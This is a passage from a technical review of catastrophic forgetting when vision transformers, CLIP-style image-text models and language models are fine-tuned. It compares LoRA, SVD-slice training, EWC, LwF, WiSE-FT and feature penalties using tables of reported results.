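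On CIFAR-100 with the small DINO model, lowering the rank of plain LoRA gave nearly the same result as using Selective LoRA. At rank 256, the largest tested, plain LoRA reached 88.36% and kept 83.08% on the source task. Selective LoRA, with λ at 1, reached 87.78% and kept 86.12%, which is about 3 points more source accuracy and half a point less target accuracy. Plain LoRA at rank 16 reached 87.77% and kept 86.24%.

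The same thing happened to a lesser extent when they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on nine other classification datasets. Before fine-tuning, CLIP averaged 66.8% on these nine. At rank 128, plain and selective LoRA both reached 81.8% on ImageNet, but the nine-dataset average was 51.4% for plain LoRA and 61.5% for selective LoRA. Plain LoRA at rank 64 scored 81.7% on ImageNet and averaged 59.5% on the other nine. Selective LoRA's advantage on those datasets therefore shrinks from 10 points at equal rank to 2 points at almost equal ImageNet accuracy. Selective LoRA did reach 82.3% on ImageNet at rank 256, higher than plain LoRA at any rank.

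Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't target forgetting directly. When they trained five randomly chosen corrections instead of the five their method selected, source accuracy was nearly the same (86.50% against 86.76%), but target accuracy was 2 points lower. The method selects corrections that are useful for the new task, while retention comes mostly from using only a few corrections.

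### A supervised model that forgets much less

Quercia and colleagues fine-tuned a Base vision transformer, pretrained on labeled ImageNet images, on eleven datasets. They used AdamW with a low learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of ten images, and averaged each result over four runs.

Full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy by 6.15 points and brought its CIFAR-100 accuracy to 92.61%. Averaged over the eleven datasets, LoRA at rank 32 lost slightly more ImageNet accuracy than full fine-tuning (8.79 points against 7.05) and was slightly less accurate on the target tasks (88.55% against 89.23%).

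LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning on nine of the eleven datasets. About half of the total difference came from Describable Textures, where LoRA lost 19.71 points and full fine-tuning lost 9.89. The exceptions were Caltech-256, a collection of 256 kinds of object, and Stanford Dogs. Forgetting after Stanford Dogs was small for most methods, probably because its photographs come from ImageNet. Quercia and colleagues used one learning rate for both methods, so the results rule out the general claim that LoRA forgets less but don't show how the two compare at their best settings.

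### Training one slice of a weight matrix

The main question in their paper is which part of a weight matrix to train. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input and produces one direction in its output. The singular value σ is the component's strength, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest. A 768 by 768 matrix has 768 components.

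The method takes 32 neighbouring components out of W, writes them as a product AB like the one in LoRA, and trains A and B while freezing everything else. At the start of training, the frozen remainder plus AB equals W, so the model's behaviour is unchanged. Unlike ordinary LoRA, which adds a new term to the matrix, this method adjusts components already in it.

Two earlier methods are special cases. PiSSA trains the strongest components, on the theory that they have the most influence and so adapt fastest. MiLoRA trains the weakest ones and assumes that changing them should do little harm because pretraining made little use of them. If MiLoRA's reasoning fully explained forgetting, forgetting would decrease steadily from the strongest components to the weakest.

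Instead, it fell and then rose again. The table gives the points of ImageNet accuracy lost after fine-tuning on three of the datasets. Caltech-101 contains images of 101 kinds of object.

| First of the 32 components | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Loss after CIFAR-100 | Loss after Textures | Loss after Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PiSSA) | 93.04% | 8.23 | 11.03 | 7.24 |
| 32 | 93.07% | 3.43 | 6.14 | 4.21 |
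| 64 | 93.10% | 3.03 | 4.34 | 3.75 |
| 128 | 93.11% | 2.98 | 4.48 | 3.36 |
| 256 | 93.11% | 2.59 | 4.05 | 3.99 |
| 512 | 93.08% | 2.54 | 5.63 | 3.48 |
| 736 (MiLoRA) | 92.95% | 3.39 | 6.20 | 5.81 |

Target accuracy barely depends on which slice of components the researcher trains, but forgetting follows a U-shaped curve as the slice's starting component changes. Averaged over the eleven datasets, training from component 256 lost 2.57 points, compared with 6.45 for PiSSA and 7.05 for full fine-tuning. The U became deeper with longer training.

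Rank also matters. At rank 8, starting from component 32 gave the lowest average loss, 1.56 points, with an average target accuracy of 89.13%. At rank 64, the same starting point lost 4.25 points and reached 89.49%. The 0.36-point gain in target accuracy is about as large as the variation between runs, so the lower rank looks like the better choice for most users. The best starting point also changes with rank, and "intermediate" covers a broad range of starting points rather than a single one.

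The pattern also appeared in DINOv2, with a larger backbone (ViT-Large). Average losses were 9.24 points for PiSSA, 4.55 when training started from component 256 of 1,024, and 7.60 for MiLoRA.

### Why both ends of the range forget more

To look for the cause, Quercia and colleagues expressed each fine-tuned matrix in terms of the original components. This separates changes in a component's strength from changes in its direction, which can rotate and mix with the directions of other components.

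The components in training changed most, as expected, but they also rotated partly into directions that belonged to frozen components. Training either end of the range disturbed the strongest components more than training the middle did. The researchers deleted components one at a time, measured the damage, and confirmed that the strongest matter most for ImageNet. When they weighted each change by that damage, the total formed a U across the range, shallow when measured in the weights and more pronounced when measured in the features of 100 pretraining images.

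The starting sizes of A and B may help explain this, though the paper doesn't make this argument. Each matrix receives the square root of a component's strength. For a component of strength 4, the two vectors have length 2, and moving one of them by 0.01 changes W by 0.02. For a component of strength 0.04, the vectors have length 0.2, and the same move changes W by only 0.002. But the move is now 5% of the vector's length instead of 0.5%, so it can turn the vector much further. Strong components would then do harm because each step changes W a lot, and weak ones because their vectors soon change direction.

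The evidence for the mechanism is correlational and comes from single models fine-tuned on Caltech-101. A stronger test would train the weakest components while preventing them from rotating towards the strongest. If forgetting then fell to the level seen when training the middle components, the spillover would be the cause.

### The same methods in a language model

Quercia and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, at rank 128. Forgetting here is not a loss of accuracy. It is a cross-entropy score that rises as the model's predictions of the next token move away from those it made before fine-tuning. These are the results for mathematics:

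| Components trained | Settings | Accuracy | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest (PiSSA) | PiSSA's own, low learning rate | 39.46% | 3.26 |
| Strongest (PiSSA) | High learning rate | 21.27% | 7.23 |
| Middle, from 2,048 of 4,096 | High learning rate | 42.49% | 3.64 |
| Middle, from 3,072 of 4,096 | High learning rate | 42.97% | 3.61 |
| Weakest (MiLoRA) | High learning rate | 32.03% | 5.00 |
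| Weakest (MiLoRA) | MiLoRA's own | 40.18% | 4.27 |

The low learning rate was 0.00002, and the high rates were 5 to 17.5 times that, depending on the task. Some PiSSA and MiLoRA runs broke down completely at a high rate, which explains their poor averages. Runs that adapted the middle components did not break down, and they learned more. PiSSA at the low rate had a better forgetting score than these runs, but its accuracy was 3.5 points lower, so both belong on the frontier.

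PiSSA and MiLoRA each did better with the settings recommended by its own inventors. A comparison that used only one method's settings would have favoured that method for reasons unrelated to which components it trains.

### Why one study lost 51 points and another lost 6

The two full fine-tuning results on CIFAR-100 differ widely, even though both studies fine-tuned every weight of a Base vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-1K images.

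| | DINO experiment (2024) | Supervised experiment (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Without labels | With labels |
| ImageNet test | Nearest neighbours | Classification accuracy, head not specified |
| Optimiser | Not specified | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.00002 |
| Training time | Up to 10,000 steps | Up to 200 epochs |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 88.13% | 92.61% |
| ImageNet points lost | 50.87 | 6.15 |

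The supervised model learned more and forgot less, so the DINO model did not pay its 51 points for extra target accuracy.

Training time can't explain the gap. Quercia and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs in batches of ten, which comes to a million steps, a hundred times as many as in the DINO experiment. They found that longer training increases forgetting, yet their model lost far less accuracy than the one in the DINO experiment.

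The difference in measurement could explain some of it, but the direction of that effect is uncertain. Compared with a nearest-neighbour test, reattaching the old ImageNet head would have made Quercia's test harsher in one respect, while fitting a new linear head might have made it more lenient. Neither study applied both tests to the same model.

Pretraining is a more plausible explanation. Fine-tuning on labels changes the training objective for a DINO model but not for a supervised one, so it might move the DINO model's features further. The results after LoRA fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 hint at this, with DINOv2 losing 14.44 points and the supervised model 6.51. But averaged over all eleven datasets, the losses were almost equal (8.71 and 8.79), and the models also differ in size and pretraining data. Supervised pretraining also doesn't always prevent forgetting. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues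 trained a supervised transformer on four datasets in turn, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, and it lost nearly everything it had learned earlier.

The learning rate has the most support from the papers' own experiments. In the DINO study, it changed retention by 10% in models with added blocks, while target accuracy stayed about the same. In the supervised study, Quercia and colleagues varied it for OLoRA, a version of LoRA that starts from a different decomposition of the weights. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, ImageNet accuracy fell by 34.94 points at a rate of 0.000005, 38.15 at 0.00002 and 60.19 at 0.0003. The highest rate also reduced target accuracy from 92.39% to 85.06%. OLoRA's loss was large even at the lowest rate, so a low learning rate doesn't prevent forgetting in every method.

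The learning rates in the two studies can't be compared directly if the optimisers differed. With a gradient of 0.001, for example, SGD at a rate of 0.01 moves a weight by 0.00001, about half as far as a typical AdamW step at 0.00002. Whether the DINO model took larger steps depends on its gradients, which the paper doesn't report. SGD alone is unlikely to be the cause, since Mai and colleagues found that it did little damage over a wide range of settings. But the lowest rate tried for full fine-tuning in the DINO experiments of 2024 and 2025 was 0.005, and the poor target scores in 2025 suggest that this was still too high.

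None of the three papers varies the learning rate for full fine-tuning and measures source accuracy at each value. An experiment to separate the causes would fine-tune a DINO backbone and a supervised backbone of the same size on CIFAR-100, with SGD and with AdamW, at six learning rates from far too low to far too high. Running each combination three times would make 72 runs. At regular intervals, each model would be tested on ImageNet with its original head (for DINO, a linear classifier fitted beforehand), with nearest neighbours and with a new linear probe.

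The frontiers would then distinguish between the explanations. If the learning rate is responsible, the DINO model should keep most of its ImageNet accuracy at low rates and still learn CIFAR-100 well. If pretraining is responsible, the DINO model should forget more than the supervised model at every level of target accuracy, whatever the learning rate. If the difference lies in the measurement, the gap should shrink when both models are evaluated with the same test. Even one run of full fine-tuning on the DINO model, using AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00002 and followed by the nearest-neighbour test, would be informative.

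## Image-text models whose pretraining data cannot be retested

For the models in those comparisons, the obvious test of forgetting was the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. CLIP has no such list of classes, and outsiders can't retest it on its training data, an internal OpenAI collection. Researchers therefore have to test it on a sample of other datasets, fine-tune it on something else, and repeat the tests.

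The amount of forgetting measured depends on the test dataset. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned every weight of a CLIP image encoder on 1,600 satellite images from EuroSAT. The model kept 84% of its original accuracy on Food-101, 74% on ImageNet-R and only 41% on CIFAR-100, so testing on Food-101 alone would have missed most of the damage.

Work on learning several tasks in turn now counts the loss of zero-shot performance separately from the forgetting of earlier tasks. *TASSO* (2026) uses "catastrophic forgetting" for the drop in performance on tasks the model learned earlier in the sequence, and "zero-shot degradation" for the drop on tasks it has never trained on.

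### Testing with class names and with linear probes

CLIP classifies images by comparing them with class names, but fine-tuning usually changes only the image encoder. The encodings of dog and cat pictures may move while those of the words "dog" and "cat" stay fixed. CLIP then misclassifies the pictures even if the encodings of dogs are still clearly separate from those of cats. The text encoder here plays the same role as an old classification head that no longer fits the fine-tuned image encoder.

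Because these models cannot be retested on their pretraining data, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) measured forgetting with linear probes in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. They report the change in probe accuracy on datasets not used in fine-tuning, so a negative number means forgetting. They describe their study as the first thorough evaluation of this kind for image-text models.

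Their appendix also reports accuracy with class names. The table gives the change in this accuracy, in percentage points, after ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. RESISC45 contains aerial scenes, MNIST handwritten digits, SVHN photographed house numbers and GTSRB German traffic signs.

| Test dataset | With class names | With a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | −46.1 | −5.7 |
| EuroSAT | −18.1 | −0.2 |
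| RESISC45 | −15.5 | −2.5 |
| MNIST | −12.2 | −0.1 |
| Describable Textures | −9.7 | −6.1 |
| SVHN | −5.5 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.4 | +1.9 |
| GTSRB | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| Average | −13.9 | −1.6 |

Most of the lost accuracy was hidden in the sense used for the earlier probe experiments, meaning that a probe could still recover it. Textures are an exception, because accuracy there fell almost two-thirds as much with the probe as with class names. But a probe needs labelled images of every class, and people often choose CLIP because they have none, so the relevant loss for them is the one in the first column.

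### Six fine-tuning methods on ten datasets

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-B/32) on ten datasets, one at a time, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001 for at least ten epochs. They compared six methods:

- Ordinary fine-tuning starts with a linear head made from the encoded class names and trains the head and the image encoder together.
- Head-first training fits the head alone before training everything.
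- L2SP adds a penalty on the squared distance between the new and old weights of the image encoder. They tried it with both of the starting points above, which makes two methods.
- FLYP trains both encoders with CLIP's own matching objective. A variant, FLYP-CE, trains both with a classification loss.

The table shows the average change in probe accuracy on the other datasets, in points. The last column is the researchers' own method, LDIFS.

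| Fine-tuned on | FLYP | FLYP-CE | Ordinary | Head first | L2SP | Head first, L2SP | Head first, LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 0.0 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | −3.4 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −0.8 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Textures | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −3.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| EuroSAT | −6.7 | −5.4 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −2.6 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
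| GTSRB | −8.5 | −3.8 | −5.9 | −0.9 | −3.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| MNIST | −8.6 | −7.5 | −8.8 | −6.0 | −2.9 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| RESISC45 | −5.4 | −3.3 | −3.8 | −2.3 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| SVHN | −10.7 | −10.4 | −11.1 | −8.7 | −2.8 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet | −1.6 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Average change | −5.1 | −3.9 | −4.4 | −2.6 | −1.6 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Average target accuracy | 92.2% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 91.6% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 91.7% |

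Training on digits did the most harm, while training on ImageNet or cars did little. Head-first training caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning on all ten datasets. Kumar's group had given reasons to expect this but never retested the old abilities. L2SP reduced forgetting even more but lowered target accuracy by about one point.

Each entry is an average over seven or eight datasets, so large gains and losses can offset each other. After ordinary fine-tuning on traffic signs, probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.6% to 59.8%, while accuracy on house numbers rose by 16.8 points, perhaps because many signs include digits. Without the house numbers dataset, the average loss would have been 9.1 points instead of 5.9.

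### Penalising changes in the features

L2SP keeps the weights close to their old values, but two very different sets of weights can compute the same features, and a small change in the weights can alter the features a lot. LDIFS penalises the change in the features directly:

loss = classification loss + λ · average of ‖Φ_new(x) − Φ_old(x)‖²

The average is over the target images x. Φ scales the features from each of five depths of the network to the same length, then joins them into one list of 5 × 50 × 768 = 192,000 numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues set λ to 10. The method protected the model much less when they used only the last layer, because the features in earlier layers could still drift.

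With head-first LDIFS, average probe accuracy on the other datasets rose after eight of the ten fine-tuning runs. The penalty uses only target images, yet it also kept the features of other datasets close to their original values. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, accuracy with class names also rose by an average of 2.0 points on the eight other datasets, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had lowered it by 13.9 points.

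Mukhoti and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and RESISC45 in turn. They compared LDIFS with the usual remedy for forgetting, which is to retrain at each stage on all the data used so far. Retraining lost only 0.02 points on SVHN, against 0.41 for LDIFS. But it lost 4.7 points on six datasets outside the sequence, while LDIFS gained 0.1. Retraining can't cover everything CLIP has learned, because nobody has examples of all of it.

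### The ImageNet-RIB benchmark

Mukhoti's losses are mostly modest. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, report far larger ones. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB (for "robustness inheritance"), uses eight datasets that show ImageNet classes in a new form:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs.
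- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 finds hard.
- ImageNet-R, -Sketch, -Cartoon and -Drawing change the style.
- ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and background.
- ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, weather effects and other distortions.

The researchers fine-tune a model on one of the eight and test it on the other seven. The score for fine-tuning on dataset i is

score(i) = 1/7 × Σ (accuracy on j after − accuracy on j before), over the seven datasets j other than i

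They repeat this for all eight datasets and average the scores. In the main experiments, every model had finished its earlier training on ImageNet-1K, so all started with a head for the same 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned the models for ten epochs using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001.

The table gives results for the Base vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. The two ImageNet models learned with extra image augmentation and regularisation.

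| First pretraining data | Size | Average accuracy before | Change, everything trained | Change, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.3 million images | 42.7% | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million images | 57.8% | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's collection | 400 million pairs | 60.6% | −38.0 | −2.0 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion pairs | 61.5% | −38.1 | −2.0 |

The model with the most pretraining started nearly 19 points ahead of the one with the least but finished about 21 points behind it (23.4% against 44.0%). A model pretrained on LAION-2B that skipped the ImageNet stage and classified using class names fell from 53.5% to 16.1%. One pretrained on 400 million LAION pairs started lower, at 50.2%, but ended higher, at 19.0%.

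Hwang and colleagues also retested ImageNet-1K itself, where accuracy fell by an average of 28.5 points for the LAION-2B model and rose by 0.6 for the ImageNet-1K model. The small gains may be inflated, because ImageNet-Cartoon, -Drawing and -C are altered copies of ImageNet's test photographs. A model fine-tuned on one of them has in effect already been trained on the images in the others, but this overlap can't explain the large losses.

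### Possible causes of the collapse

High starting accuracy is not enough to cause the collapse, since the ImageNet-21k model started within four points of the LAION-2B model and lost only 5.5. Training on captions is not enough either. Among CLIP models with 32-pixel patches, the loss was 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION pairs, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion. Hwang and colleagues downloaded these models instead of training them, so the models may differ in more than the amount of data.

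Another possible explanation, overfitting, didn't fit the results well. If the largest models memorised the small datasets sooner, they should have learned them fastest, but the ImageNet-21k model learned fastest and the OpenAI model slowest. The accuracy of the OpenAI and LAION-2B models on the other datasets also dropped early in training. Using held-out images to decide when to stop didn't help the LAION-2B model, which still lost 40.4 points.

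The collapse also happens when the fine-tuning images are ordinary photographs. When the researchers fine-tuned on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, the LAION-2B model lost 32.5 points on ImageNet-R, 32.0 on ImageNet-Sketch and 16.2 on ImageNet-V2, while the ImageNet-1K model gained a little on all three. Missing classes also can't be the whole cause. Some of the benchmark's datasets cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so fine-tuning on them could have biased the head against the absent ones, as in Mai's models. But the validation set covers all the classes, and the LAION-2B model still lost an average of 23.1 points on the eight variants, compared with 38.1 in the benchmark.

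The size of the fine-tuning dataset did matter. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION-2B model on subsets of ImageNet's training images. With few images per class, accuracy fell steeply on both ordinary photographs and the variants, but it recovered as the number of images grew. They conclude that dataset size is a major factor, though they don't know the mechanism.

Two other experiments support this. Mukhoti and colleagues and Xia each fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001, then tested it on CIFAR-100 using class names. Accuracy fell by 24.6 points in Mukhoti's experiment, which used 19,600 training images, and by about 36 points in Xia's, which used 1,600 images and far fewer training steps. Mukhoti and colleagues initialized their classification head from the class names, which may also have limited the drop.

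### How much depends on the training settings

Hwang and colleagues also tried learning rates down to 0.00005, a twentieth of the original. The LAION-2B model forgot less but still lost much more than the 5.5 points that the ImageNet-21k model lost. They conclude that lowering the learning rate does not solve the problem.

Mukhoti's results suggest that forgetting depends more on the training settings than this test implies. Both groups fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on the few thousand pictures in Stanford Cars and tested it with class names. In Hwang's experiment, average accuracy on the eight ImageNet variants fell from 41.4% to 3.9%. In Mukhoti's, average accuracy on eight other datasets fell by 4.8 points. The tests differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. Mukhoti and colleagues trained for longer, 35 epochs, but they used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001 instead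 of SGD.

Xia's results show a similar sensitivity to learning rate. After full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, the model kept 55.0% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy at the lowest learning rate, 0.000003, and 3.7% at the highest, 0.0001.

The evidence on LoRA is even less consistent. When Xia chose the best learning rate for each method on held-out target images, LoRA reached 95.2% on EuroSAT and kept 86.4% of CIFAR-100 accuracy, while full fine-tuning reached 97.2% and kept 41.2%. On Oxford Pets, LoRA did better on both measures, reaching 89.9% and keeping 97.7%, while full fine-tuning reached 88.3% and kept 21.8%. In Hwang's tests with class names, however, LoRA was the worst method for the LAION-2B model with 16-pixel patches. The model lost 52.5 of its original 53.5 points, which looks more like a failed training run than a property of LoRA.

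### Changes inside the models

Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ImageNet-R and used CKA to compare each layer's features before and after. Later layers changed more than earlier ones in every model, but in the OpenAI and LAION-2B models the early layers also changed unusually strongly. The second linear layer in the sixth block's small network stood out, changing much more than the layer just before it. The researchers suspect a link with forgetting but did not test it, for example by freezing that layer.

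CKA may be more useful as a warning of forgetting. Xia calculated it on a few hundred unlabelled target images for each of 48 fine-tuning runs, then ranked the runs by the result. This ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with a ranking by how much CIFAR-100 accuracy the runs kept, and a ranking made after the first of six epochs was almost as accurate. A user could therefore choose between several runs without building a test for the old abilities. Xia checked this only on CLIP models and short training runs.

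### Protecting the old model

Hwang's benchmark also compares three well-known defences. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty for moving important weights:

penalty = λ/2 · Σ Fᵢ · (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

Fᵢ, the Fisher information, is large when a small change in weight i strongly alters the model's output probabilities. It estimates the curvature in the quadratic account of forgetting, so EWC lets weights move freely where the loss is flat. L2SP is the special case that penalizes changes to every weight equally. Estimating F properly requires images from the old task, which CLIP's users don't have.

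Learning without Forgetting (LwF) avoids this requirement. Before fine-tuning, the old model classifies the target images, and its probabilities become a second set of labels. If the old model gave a picture 70% for "sports car" and 20% for "convertible", training penalises the new model for deviating from those probabilities. Hwang and colleagues halve the logits before converting them to probabilities, which makes the smaller probabilities count for more. LwF resembles LDIFS, but constrains only the final outputs.

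The third defence comes after training. WiSE-FT averages the old and new weights:

final weights = α · old + (1 − α) · new

If forgetting grows with the square of the distance from the pretrained weights, moving only halfway to the fine-tuned weights causes a quarter of the forgetting. Moving halfway also often preserves more than half of the gain on the target task. A model soup extends this idea by averaging the weights of several models. Hwang and colleagues average four: the pretrained model and three versions of it fine-tuned ordinarily, with EWC, and with LwF.

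The table gives the changes in points for the ViT-B/16 models. The first two columns are benchmark scores, and the last is accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

| Method | ImageNet-1K model | LAION-2B model | LAION-2B model, on ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | +0.7 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| Everything | +1.3 | −38.1 | −28.5 |
| Head first, then everything | +2.3 | −37.1 | −25.9 |
| EWC | +2.8 | −12.5 | −6.7 |
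| LwF | +3.1 | −33.9 | −21.8 |
| WiSE-FT, half and half | +3.6 | −21.6 | −9.6 |
| Model soup | +3.9 | −17.9 | −7.3 |

All the defences against forgetting helped the ImageNet-1K model, and the soup helped most. For the LAION-2B model, none came close to head-only training. Head-only training also fitted the fine-tuning images better than two of the defences, averaging 83.7% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for WiSE-FT and 79.7% for EWC. LwF fitted the images almost perfectly but hardly reduced the forgetting.

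Using 90% old weights and 10% new in WiSE-FT reduced the LAION-2B model's loss to 2.4 points. Hwang and colleagues found this ratio by looking at the benchmark results, and a model with so small a share of new weights has probably learned less of the new task. An even mixture can be enough after gentler fine-tuning. It raised the share of CIFAR-100 accuracy that Xia's EuroSAT model kept from 43.9% to 90.8%, and the model still scored 94.5% on EuroSAT. Mukhoti and colleagues chose the mixture by target accuracy and cut the average probe loss from 5.6 points to 1.2 after fine-tuning on EuroSAT, but only from 11.0 to 7.2 after SVHN.

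### Does more pretraining make forgetting worse?

Hwang's main finding seems to contradict *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, by Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022). They pretrained vision transformers and ResNets of several sizes on ImageNet-21k, then trained them on five classes of CIFAR-10, followed by the other five. The smallest transformer, with 5.7 million weights, lost about 6.5 points on the first five classes, while the largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than half a point. ResNets trained from scratch did not show this benefit of size.

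More pretraining data also reduced forgetting. A small transformer pretrained on one-sixteenth of ImageNet-21k lost about 3 points, and using more of the dataset reduced the loss. Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models forget less partly because they store different classes in more separate directions, so adjusting one disturbs the others less. They measured how much the features of CIFAR-10 classes overlap, on a scale where zero means no shared directions. The overlap was 0.907 in a ResNet-101 trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained one.

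Ramasesh's experiments measure how much a model forgets of a small task it has just learned by fine-tuning, while Hwang's measure the loss of abilities it acquired in pretraining. A model could still recognize airplanes and cats after losing much of what it learned from the rest of ImageNet-21k, and Ramasesh's test would not detect that loss.

The two studies also cover different ranges of pretraining set size. Ramasesh's largest pretraining set had 14 million labelled images. At that size, Hwang's losses were also small: 5.5 points with extra augmentation and 0.1 without. The collapse appeared only in models pretrained on 400 million or more captioned images. Ramasesh and colleagues also tried several learning rates and compared the resulting frontiers. Most of Hwang's scores come from a single learning rate, which may suit some pretrained models better than others.

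Mukhoti's results are closer to Ramasesh's, even though they concern abilities from pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned several models on the full ImageNet training set and tested them on five other datasets. Among Base transformers with 16-pixel patches, a model pretrained on 1.3 million images lost 5.1 points, one pretrained on 70 million image-text pairs lost 3.9, and CLIP lost 2.9. A larger CLIP model lost 2.3. The models' pretraining methods also differed, so this is only weak evidence that more pretraining data reduces forgetting.

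But it does show that a model pretrained on 400 million pairs can perform well after fine-tuning. The target dataset had 1.28 million images, and the learning rate was low. Extensive pretraining may cause a model to lose more under harsh training on a small dataset, yet still help it under gentle training on a large one. Testing this would require pretraining one architecture on 14 million, 100 million and two billion pairs from the same source, then comparing frontiers for small and large target datasets.

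### Retrieval and other uses

People also use image-text models to search, and fine-tuning for one kind of search can damage another. In *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the image encoders of two newer models, SigLIP and TIPS, to find pictures of the same product, species or dish. They tested each model on image search in other domains and, with the original text encoder, on matching photographs with captions. The table gives the changes, in points, after ordinary fine-tuning.

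| Fine-tuned on | SigLIP, other images | SigLIP, captions | TIPS, other images | TIPS, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | +0.3 | −3.0 | +0.2 | −4.3 |
| Clothing | −0.1 | −6.9 | −0.3 | −10.9 |
| Online products | −6.0 | −12.8 | −7.7 | −18.3 |
| Plants and animals | −1.6 | −16.4 | −4.8 | −35.6 |
| Food | −7.7 | −12.8 | −1.3 | −15.4 |

Fine-tuning damaged the image features less than their agreement with the text encoder. In all ten runs, caption matching declined more than image-to-image comparison. After training on plants and animals, TIPS was still nearly as good at comparing images, but the share of captions and photographs it matched correctly at the first attempt fell from 64.2% to 28.6%. In Mukhoti's results, classification using class names similarly declined more than classification using probes.

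Fine-tuning for text search can harm classification. According to *CLIP-FMoE* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on long captions raised a large CLIP's average retrieval score from 63.3 to 76.7 but lowered its average accuracy at classifying images by class name by nearly 4 points. In *ERCLIP* (2026), two designs for long captions lost 3.2 to 6.1 points on ImageNet, and a third lost 12.4 to 14.3. Penalizing departures from the original model recovered only about 2 of those points.

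Some users want CLIP to notice word order and relations, such as which of two objects is on top. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds that most methods for teaching this also lower classification and retrieval scores. Its own method freezes the image encoder and trains the text encoder, and classification scores fall very little.

For image search, Ypsilantis and colleagues combined L2SP with a simplified LDIFS that uses only the last layer. They applied the feature penalty to ImageNet pictures instead of target images. These are the results for SigLIP on online products:

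| Method | Product search | Change, other images | Change, captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.9 | −6.0 | −12.8 |
| L2SP | 74.7 | −3.0 | −7.6 |
| Feature penalty on product images | 69.5 | −1.4 | −2.7 |
| Feature penalty on ImageNet images | 75.9 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| WiSE-FT, half and half | 65.4 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| L2SP and ImageNet penalty | 75.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The penalty works better on general pictures from ImageNet because it leaves the model free to change how it represents products. Keeping the features of product images fixed makes products harder to tell apart, which works against the new task. The penalty needed no captions to preserve the match between images and captions. The image scores may be slightly inflated because ImageNet is also one of the test domains.

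Ypsilantis and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the average of two validation scores, one on the target domain and one on held-out ImageNet pictures. They point out that a validation set of only target images would be unsuitable, because the best weight for the feature penalty on such a set would be zero.

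## Measuring forgetting in language models

A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, instead of sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes. It learns facts, grammar, arithmetic and programming from this task, and fine-tuning can damage any of them. No single test covers them all, so researchers use several measures, which can give quite different results for the same model.

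### Four measures

The closest equivalent of the source loss is the loss on general text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at p = 0.25 it is 1.39. If the average rises after fine-tuning, the model has become worse at predicting general text. This measure needs no questions or labels, but it doesn't show which abilities have declined.

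Scoring a model on the real next token can also hide forgetting, because gains on some passages offset losses on others. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, therefore scored the fine-tuned model against the original model's predictions. Quercia and colleagues used the same cross-entropy score for LLaMA-2. The score can rise even when fine-tuning corrects a mistake, so it reflects improvements as well as damage.

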